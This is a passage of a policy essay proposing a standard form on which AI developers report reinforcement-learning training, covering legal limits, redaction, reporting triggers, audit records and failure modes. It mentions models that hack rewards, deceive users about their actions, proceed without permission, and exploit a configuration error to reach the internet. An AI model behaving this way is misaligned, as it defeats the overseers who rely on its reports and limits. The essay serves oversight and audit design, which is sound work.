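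The form is also shorter for a company that trains on fewer kinds of task. A company with one environment group gives 26 answers. Looking for reward hacks is the expensive part. OpenAI estimates that its live monitoring adds 20% to the computation being monitored, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The form requires developers to describe how they looked, not to monitor on that scale, so a small company could answer that its staff read 500 rollouts.

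In the United States, a company can challenge a reporting rule under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Since the Supreme Court's Zauderer decision of 1985, courts have been fairly lenient when a state makes a business disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about its own services, but much stricter when it makes the business express a view. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech.

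The safest questions therefore ask for facts, such as the longest gap in tokens. A question like "Could your rewards give the model dangerous goals?" would invite a lawsuit. The field on reward hacks is the most open to challenge because "cheating" sounds like a confession, though it helps that the developer's own intention decides what counts as a hack. A confidential filing is probably safer than a published one, since companies already file tax and safety records without much constitutional difficulty. A constitutional objection could still succeed against a badly worded public form.

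The last objection is that regulators lack the staff to read the reports. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's assessment took about fifteen interviews and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks on one subject at one company. A regulator that did the same at ten developers every year would need about six people, from a field where experts are scarce.

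Reading a form takes far less time than carrying out an assessment, and if every developer uses the same units, software can pick out the answers that have changed. Even an unread report has some value, because someone at the developer had to examine the logs to write it, and investigators can consult it after an incident. But a regulator with no experts would miss most of what the form offers.

### Redaction

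SB 53 and the EU Code deal with secrecy in opposite ways. Under the California Legislature's rule, a developer may remove from its published documents whatever it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. If this rule applied to the form, Model M's published coding entry might include:

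> Builder: 70% two sellers [names removed as a trade secret, because they would show competitors which environments we buy], 30% developer.

A reader can see what kind of fact is missing and judge the reason given for leaving it out. But no official approves the redaction, and the section requiring the developer to keep the full text gives nobody a right to read it. The Attorney General might obtain it in an investigation, but would first need a reason to investigate.

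In Europe, the AI Office receives the Model Report almost unredacted and keeps it confidential. This avoids excessive redaction but gives the public little information, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials have overlooked something.

A rule could combine the two by requiring the developer to file the full form with the regulator and publish a version with marked and justified deletions. The regulator could order the developer to restore anything it had removed without good reason. The rest of the public version must match the filed text, because a developer can also mislead by rewording. In August, for example, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put the central estimate just below two in the private version and added that the true figure might plausibly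 be higher.

METR read the private version and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### What a report at release misses

Release is a natural time to publish the public version, because the totals are final and customers are about to use the model. It is too late for the regulator's version, because a company may already be using the model internally. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 and had not released any of them when METR's assessment appeared on 5 November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If reports were due at release, none would yet have been due for these models. Staff who used the company's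 most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Those estimates come from informal polls and interviews, but they suggest that staff were already using the model for a lot of their work.

Such a rule would not cover a model that the developer never releases. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it deceived users about its own actions more often than its predecessor did and went ahead with tasks without permission. OpenAI hopes to do further RL on the same underlying model. The next version may be trained in many of the same environments, so an auditor would want to know what went wrong with Astra.

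Models also cause incidents during training. In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped RL training of its most capable models and resumed it on 1 October, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's law and the EU Code, applies to models that the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally.

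A report before the training run can still influence it, but it contains only plans. Reports at fixed intervals are easy to enforce, but a fault that appears the day after one report goes unreported until the next. Reports on request are the least burdensome, but they depend on an official who already knows what to ask. A report after a change arrives when it matters, provided that the developer cannot decide for itself what counts as a change. A good rule would require reports at several of these times and ask for only a few fields in most of them.

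### The proposals of late 2026

Three proposals from the autumn of 2026 would give a new reader some information about training. The one closest to RL comes from OpenAI, which wants developers to build safety cases for their RL runs. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries.

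The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines that OpenAI published on 29 September. Under them, developers would check training tasks for exploitable faults, have graders penalise hacks, keep graders from seeing the model's private reasoning, and store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. They would also track how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and set a level at which training must stop. OpenAI calls the safety case an "aspirational north star" and admits that it cannot yet make one for AI as rigorous as those in aviation.

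A safety case of this kind would contain much of the information the form requests about graders and hacks. It might contain nothing about horizons, since no guideline in that summary covers episode length or how far back a reward counts. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, that it has introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. This timing is better than in any current law. The reviewers OpenAI names are its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so regulators and the public may not see the case.

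OpenAI went further around the start of December and proposed that companies prove their safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. It would measure capability mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other evaluations. This is a poor trigger for RL because perplexity can miss the gains that RL produces. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity does not capture gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, which models improve largely through RL. A model could therefore become much more capable during an RL run without reaching the level at which its developer must prove its safeguards.

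Amodei's proposal relies more on giving people access than on sending them documents. On 12 September he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access so that they could verify its safety measures, report incidents and assess "models' alignment during training", as quoted in The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026). By 15 October, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators get less access, and those on the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval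 to publish.

This team could probably learn everything in the form, including episode lengths, although Anthropic has not promised to publish any of it. The separate METR assessment shows how much may be withheld from the public. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Unlike METR, however, bank examiners answer to a regulator with legal powers. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". A standard form would help such a small team decide what to look at first.

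Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match Amodei's commitment. Singh reports that METR and Redwood Research have since found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, so outsiders have had at least some access there. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. None of the five is specifically about rewards or episode lengths, though a law giving embedded evaluators a right to training records would cover both.

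The third proposal is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), they agreed to monitor their models "during training and deployment", have an internal team check these controls, and bring in an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board receives the results.

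The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The auditor checks a company's controls, so it would look at rewards only if the company had a control on them, such as a rule that no grader may read private reasoning, and at horizons only if the company had set itself a limit. Anthropic cites the accord in announcing its evaluators, but that programme began as Amodei's own commitment. The signatories also agreed that it might make sense to turn these steps into law, which gives legislators an opportunity to do so.

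The accord does settle who inside the company should be responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the EU Code similarly requires providers to assign four duties: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. For an RL report, the head of training could write the answers and the assurance team could check them before a board member signs.

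### Change triggers

The rule should use numerical triggers where possible, because a phrase like "material change" lets the developer decide when to report. The numbers below are judgements, and a regulator should revise them with experience. After each triggering event, the developer would send the regulator a short notice that updates only the affected fields.

| Event | Deadline | In Model M's training |
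|---|---|---|
| The developer adds an environment group, or replaces a group's reward source, and expects the group to use over 1% of RL computation | 15 days | Twice: it added computer use and replaced the preference model |
| The longest gap between an action and the event that decides its reward doubles in any group | 15 days | No |
| RL computation exceeds the plan or the last reported total by 25% | 15 days | No |
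| The model cheats successfully in over 1% of a group's episodes | 15 days | Once: 1.2% in coding |
| The developer finds that a grader could read private reasoning, in any number of episodes | 15 days | Once: in conversation, after training |
| The developer finds that the model may have reached one of its own danger thresholds | 15 days | No |
| The developer pauses, rolls back or abandons a run because of the model's behaviour | 72 hours | Once: a run that exploited a faulty test |
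| The model reaches a system outside its environment without permission | 72 hours | No |

Model M's developer would send five notices, which seems bearable for a run of that size. The two deadlines match the incident-reporting deadlines in California and New York. OpenAI would have had to send notices for its September breach and for its August finding that the unreleased Astra might have reached a critical level of cyber ability. Anthropic would have had to send one for its February decision to discard three days of training.

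The 25% trigger also covers products whose training never stops. If Model M's developer kept doing RL after release, it would report again after another 0.6×10²⁶ operations. A company could avoid this trigger by training slowly, so developers should also have to report every six months.

### Who gets each answer, and when

The table uses four reporting times. The developer files a plan before RL begins and sends notices after the events above. It files a full report before staff outside the training team start using the model, then updates it at release and every six months. It publishes the public version at release. Auditors and embedded evaluators may read everything on the developer's premises at any time, so the table names them only where they are the main readers. Firms that build on the model read the public version.

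| Field | Reader | Moment | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total computation; split by stage | Regulator exactly; public in bands, such as an RL share of 25–50% | Plan, full report, release | Shows the scale of RL without giving competitors the recipe |
| Each group's share and split of RL computation | Regulator | Plan, full report | Shows which rewards to examine first; competitors could copy it |
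| Hardware time; method of counting | Regulator | Full report | Only useful for checking the totals |
| Training by other companies | Public | Release | Customers should know whose model lies underneath |
| Abandoned runs | Regulator | Notice, full report | A developer may have abandoned a run because of bad behaviour |
| Task type | Public | Plan to regulator, release to public | Shows what the model practised and gives little away |
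| Tools and network access | Regulator | Plan, notice | Only useful for preventing escapes if it arrives before or during the run |
| Reward sources, including rewards that apply to all groups | Regulator in full; public by type | Plan, notice, release | Suggests which habits to look for |
| Full criteria for AI graders | Auditors and evaluators on the premises; regulator on request | From the start of RL | Competitors could copy them and later models could learn them |
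| Combination of scores | Regulator | Full report | Shows which part of the reward does the teaching; easy to copy |
| Result or steps; reach of the reward; longest gap | Regulator exactly; public in bands | Plan, notice, release | Researchers need horizons from many models to study their effects |
| Episode lengths; limits; weighting; memory | Regulator | Full report | Needed to interpret the horizon |
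| Longest episodes | Public | Release | Customers learn how long a job the model has practised |
| Builder | Regulator | Full report | Reveals flaws that several developers share; sellers' names are a fair secret |
| Private reasoning seen by graders | Public | Notice to regulator, release to public | Shows how far to trust the model's written reasoning; no use to competitors |
| Known reward hacks | Regulator first, then public | Notice, release | Customers can guard against them; the regulator can delay details that would help attackers |
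| Log of changes | Regulator | Notice, full report | Links a new behaviour to a change in training |
| How the developer chose between versions | Regulator | Full report | Selection can reward behaviour over a longer period than the training horizon |

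## Checking a report and the ways reporting fails

A developer that files a report holds almost all the evidence for it, so a regulator or auditor has to decide how much of the report to believe. Six checks help, listed from least to most expensive: checking that the report is complete, checking that it is consistent with itself, comparing it with records, examining samples of episodes and grader code, conducting interviews, and replaying part of the run.

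### Completeness and consistency

Model M's developer must give 77 answers. The reader checks that none of them is blank and that the shares of the environment groups add up to 100%, then compares the report with the developer's earlier filings. If the plan filed before RL included a cybersecurity group and the full report has none, the log of changes should show when the developer dropped it. The reader can also compare the report with the developer's advertising. A company that promotes its model for day-long programming jobs but reports no episode longer than an hour may have left something out.

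The consistency check is arithmetic. Model M's developer reported 1.0×10²⁶ operations for rollouts, which at 10¹² per token is enough for 10¹⁴ tokens, or 100 trillion. The form doesn't ask how many episodes the run contained, so the reader has to request that number, and the rule should add the question. Suppose the developer answers that there were 2 billion episodes, averaging 28,000 tokens:

2×10⁹ × 28,000 = 5.6×10¹³ tokens

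These episodes account for 56% of the computation. The other 44 trillion tokens are unexplained, a gap much larger than the developer's claimed counting error of under 10%.

| Possible explanation | How worrying | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| The model also read files and test results, which costs as much per token as writing | Innocent | How many tokens did the model read in each group? |
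| Some episodes crashed, and the developer listed only those that received a score | Innocent if the crashes had technical causes | How many episodes started, and why did the unscored ones stop? |
| The average comes from early in the run, before episodes grew longer | An honest mistake, but the report is wrong | What was the average in each month? |
| The developer counted only the last stretch of episodes in which the model restarted from a summary | Troubling, because it hides the longest episodes | How often did the model restart, and which stretches does the count include? |
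| The developer left out an environment group | Troubling | Which environments appear in the scheduling logs, and to which group does each belong? |
| The total includes rollouts from an abandoned run | Troubling if the model's behaviour ended the run | Which run produced them, and why did it stop? |
| The model wrote the extra text to train another model | Troubling if the other model's report omits it | Which model trained on this text? |

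The most likely explanation for the gap is that the model also read tokens from its tools. Only coding and computer use involve tools. In the sample of Model M's episodes, these two groups wrote 65% of the tokens, which would be about 36 trillion of the 56 trillion. To fill the gap, they would need to have read 44 trillion, or 1.2 tokens for each one written, which is believable for a model that opens large files. But they would then have used about 80% of the rollout computation, and the form lists them at only 65% of the RL. Reading cannot explain the whole gap unless the developer calculated the groups' shares from written tokens alone, so the next question is how it calculated them. The abandoned run explains little, because it used 0.1×10²⁶ operations, enough for at most 10 trillion tokens.

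Other figures are more consistent with each other. The longest coding episodes took nine hours and produced a million tokens. At 50 tokens per second, generating those tokens takes about five and a half hours, which leaves about three and a half for running tests. But a developer that invented a consistent set of numbers would pass every check of this kind.

### The records to keep

To find out whether the numbers are true, the reader needs records from the run, and in RL the most useful ones have often gone. Training software typically discards the rollouts after each update, according to Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*. A reporting rule should therefore specify what to keep. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists records for any kind of training: the versions of datasets and code, a snapshot of the software, the run settings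 and random seeds, the type of chip, and the logs. RL needs some more:

- every version of each environment and grader, with the dates of use
- the instructions the model received, and how often the software drew each task
- random samples of episodes from each environment group and length band, with their scores
- saved versions of the model from throughout the run

The environment versions matter because replica websites and software projects change. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a paper on training a model for office work, describes a system that restores the files, services and tools an agent was using, and does not replay an episode if the environment or grader no longer matches the original. Without the old versions, an auditor who reran an episode might get a different score even if the original was reported honestly.

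Developers can keep track of environments at scale. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes how AI agents build DeepSeek's environments and its researchers run an internal platform that tracks them all, checks their quality and exports them in standard formats. To meet a reporting requirement, a developer with such a platform would mainly have to stop overwriting old versions.

Storage is a smaller obstacle than it sounds. At four bytes per token, all 100 trillion tokens of Model M's rollouts would take up 400 terabytes, which fits on twenty large hard disks. Each saved version of the model takes at least a terabyte, and more if an auditor needs to continue training from it exactly as the developer did.

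The rollouts are also worth stealing. Sheng and colleagues trained a small model from before RL, by ordinary imitation, on rollouts that another copy had produced during 1,000 steps of RL, without giving it scores or separating right answers from wrong ones. A model with 1.7 billion parameters came within one percentage point of the RL-trained copy on three sets of tests using only the rollouts from the last step, 0.1% of the total. A smaller model needed the last 50 steps. A thief with the end of Model M's archive might therefore copy much of what its RL achieved, so the archive should stay with the developer.

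### Fingerprints filed in advance

The regulator can hold digital fingerprints of the records instead. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that software calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different number, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the number. One combined fingerprint can cover millions of files. If Model M's developer files fingerprints every week, an auditor who later asks for the coding grader as it stood in March can recalculate its fingerprint and compare it with the one filed in March to see whether anyone has altered the file since.

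The developer must file before it learns which records the auditor will inspect. In *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking the training behind scientific results, the person training the model files a fingerprint of the saved versions after each pass through the data. A random number generated after the filing then determines which stretches of training are checked. The person keeps the records of those stretches and deletes the rest, which also reduces storage.

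A fingerprint cannot guarantee that a record is true. If a developer writes a false entry on Monday and files its fingerprint on Friday, the fingerprint only shows that the entry existed by Friday. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, makes the same point after fingerprinting and replaying the logs of RL agents on two toy problems. Fingerprints also cannot reveal a run that the developer never recorded. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats ruling out undeclared computing work as a separate task. A regulator could start by comparing the reported hardware hours with the developer's scheduling logs and cloud bills.

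### Samples, grader code and interviews

The auditor, not the developer, should choose which episodes to read. If 300 random episodes from a group contain no cheating, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1%, the latest figure for Model M's coding, would take about 3,000 clean episodes.

The auditor should draw the 300 episodes separately from each group and length band. A sample drawn from the whole run would include about seven coding episodes and only three episodes of a million tokens, although episodes of that length used 36% of the computation. A person would need more than a working week to read a single million-token episode, so software has to pick out suspicious passages. The auditor should also read some passages that the software did not flag, since Anthropic's experience shows that searches miss things.

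Grader code is shorter and often more revealing. The auditor can see from it whether the grader receives the model's private reasoning, whatever the company's policy is. The auditor can also submit a known cheat, such as the leap-year function that contains only the four tested answers, and see what score it gets. An AI grader should be tested the same way, with a flattering answer or a report full of needless caveats.

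Interviews can supply what the logs omit, especially the reasons for a change. The engineer who built a replica shop may know that the model found a trick in its second week, while the log records only "checker updated". Interviews are less useful when a manager is in the room. Auditors should talk separately to the people who built an environment and those who watched the run, ask what staff call each group among themselves, and check the answers against the dated records.

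### Replaying part of the run and proving the training data

The most expensive check is to repeat some of the training and compare the results. Research on proving what data went into a model starts from the same idea. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) have the developer hand over a transcript containing the data, the code and the saved versions of the model. An auditor then tests the transcript in three ways:

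- A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and the effect then fades. The auditor checks whether each saved version shows this effect for the data the developer claims to have just used.
- Software derives the order of the data from a fingerprint of the whole dataset. Changing one item changes the entire order, which makes it very hard to invent a second dataset that leads to the same model.
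- The auditor retrains suspicious stretches and compares the result with the next saved version.

Most of the experiments used a small language model with 124 million parameters. The tests exposed transcripts that joined two different runs, contained invented versions of the model, or claimed data that the developer had left out of training. Excluding retraining, the tests used about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. Secretly added data was harder to find, and the memory test missed it completely because an auditor cannot test for undisclosed text. Retraining the part of the run where the data was added did reveal it, but a modest amount hidden in a few parts could escape detection.

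Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to RL, because the model writes the rollouts during training and the developer cannot fix their order in advance. A developer could still file fingerprints of its tasks and graders before the run, but these would not show what the model wrote.

Later work helps check separate parts of an RL step. *TOPLOC* (2025) checks whether a text came from the declared model and prompt, and in its experiments it caught every unauthorised change without a false alarm. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) used it in a real RL run to check rollouts generated on computers that the organisers did not trust. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating, and the organisers could speed it up further by checking a random sample. A regulator could use the same method to check the organisers. An auditor can then rerun the grader on the stored rollouts, which takes little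 computing power when the grader is a program, and repeat the weight update.

An honest developer could fail a long replay of a training run, so auditors should replay short stretches, each from a saved version of the model. Sheng and colleagues replayed an RL run from the same starting model with the same rollouts, scores and settings. The copy improved at first, but by step 100 its score on a mathematics test had fallen almost to zero. Tiny numerical differences between the two runs can start the collapse. Once the copy has drifted from the model that wrote the rollouts, comparing each rollout with the average pushes the copy further away.

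Exact replay would avoid the problem. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) exactly reproduced 2,100 training steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, but this was supervised fine-tuning of a small add-on to each model. RL is harder to reproduce because the program that generates rollouts and the program that updates the weights usually calculate slightly different probabilities. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents a way to make them match exactly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes similar work by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which led to fully reproducible but slower RL training.

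The fewer false steps a run contains, the more steps an auditor must replay to have a good chance of catching one. Xia and colleagues calculate that checking 10 random steps in a 200-step run gives a 5% chance of catching a single false step, and a 41% chance of catching at least one if there are ten. If 1% of the steps in a 10,000-step run were false, a 90% chance of catching one would take about 230 checks. For RL on the scale of Model M's, replaying those 230 steps in full would use 5.5×10²⁴ operations, more than half the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for the most advanced models.

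An auditor can save work by checking the steps that look unusual in the developer's own logs. When the developer had altered the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, this method cut audit time by 49% or 67%, depending on the size of the change. When the developer had skipped updates, the logs looked normal and the audit took 38% longer than random checking.

Replay also exposes the developer's secrets to whoever does it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes using a data centre that both sides trust. Cryptographic proofs could in principle confirm a training run without revealing the data. However, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes them as much harder for training than for checking a model's answers, and describes the existing systems as early prototypes. For now, a regulator should replay a few steps after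 an incident or a suspicious answer, and rely on records and samples the rest of the time.

### How reporting fails

The most common failure will probably be stock phrases such as "uses a diverse mix of high-quality rewards", which is true of any model and gives an auditor no information. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) criticized developers for making general, unverifiable claims about the data for fine-tuning, reward models and RL. Software can find stock phrases by comparing reports. If the RL computation triples from one model to the next but the wording stays the same, the developer has not updated its answer. California's SB 53 bans false statements, but that does not help because vague sentences are seldom false.

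A developer can also choose labels that look harmless. A group in which the model practises breaking into servers could appear as "system administration", and a reward for keeping users in the conversation could appear as "engagement quality". The tools often reveal the mislabelling, since system administration rarely requires a password cracker. Sampled episodes and the names engineers use in the code are also good evidence. A growing share of computation under "other" is another warning sign.

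An average episode length can conceal long episodes, and a developer can lower it by adding many short ones. Suppose Model M's developer added 2 billion conversations of 1,000 tokens each. They would take only 2% of the rollout computation but would roughly halve the average length, from 28,000 to 14,500 tokens. The share of tokens in million-token episodes would barely change, from 36% to 35%. A falling average with a nearly unchanged share of long episodes is therefore a sign that the developer has added short episodes to lower the average. A developer that reports an average instead of the required length bands should have to resubmit its answer.

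The hardest failure to spot is training that moves into a stage nobody reports. Results from Sheng and colleagues show how a developer could do this. The developer would train Model M with RL as before, then take a copy from before RL, train that copy to imitate the last 0.1% of the rollouts (100 billion tokens), and release it. Even a hundred passes over those tokens would take only 3×10²⁵ operations, an eighth of the computation used for RL. The developer could then claim that the released model had no RL. The computation would still count as synthetic data, but the report would no longer include answers on rewards, horizons and hacks.

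This may not work as well at Model M's size, since the largest model in the experiments had 4 billion parameters. Sheng and colleagues also measured test scores, not habits. But the goblin habit in OpenAI's models spread partly through text written by earlier models. The rule should count RL on any model whose text trains the released one as part of the released model's RL, if the same developer trained both. Without that rule, the signs of such RL are a large amount of synthetic data from an unnamed model and a sudden jump in ability after a short stage of fine-tuning.

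Reports also go out of date, often without any intent to deceive. A developer might file an accurate report in March, and by June customers could be using a model with three more months of RL. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* suggests tying each claim to a fingerprint of the model file, so that anyone who downloads the model can check that the claim applies to it. Customers who use a model over the internet never see the file, so an auditor would have to compare the fingerprint in the report with the file on the company's servers. Release notes newer than the last entry in the log of changes are a simpler sign that a report is out of date.

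### How well developers document models now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that the average had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40.7. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data and training computation were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

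Part of the fall may be because the 2025 edition of the index changed many indicators and added new companies. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training computation in 2024 but not in 2025, although its overall score was among the highest.

Signatories of the EU Code scored slightly higher than other companies in the index, mostly because they published more about matters such as usage policies. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, mid-2026), a comparison of 39 models for the German public sector, found a similar gap. It scored each model on 21 documentation questions based on the EU AI Act. Models from signatories averaged 27.6 points out of 42, against 26.3 for the others.

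| Subject | Signatories | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Use and deployment | 63.0% | 46.8% |
| Training and data | 45.1% | 51.2% |
| Computation and energy | 5.6% | 16.7% |

The signatories did worse on the two subjects closest to an RL report, but this does not show that signing makes companies more secretive. The 18 models from signatories came from only four companies, while the other group contained more models with published weights, whose developers usually document more. Many of the models, such as GPT-4o and Gemma 2, also came out before the Code existed. Signatories may also have given the AI Office information that they never published, which neither study could score.

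The 2024 edition of the index offers some support for a form with fixed questions. That year the researchers asked companies to report on the index's 100 indicators, and every company that had also taken part in 2023 disclosed something new, on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 several companies did not send a report, and the researchers had to gather the information on six of the 13 companies themselves.
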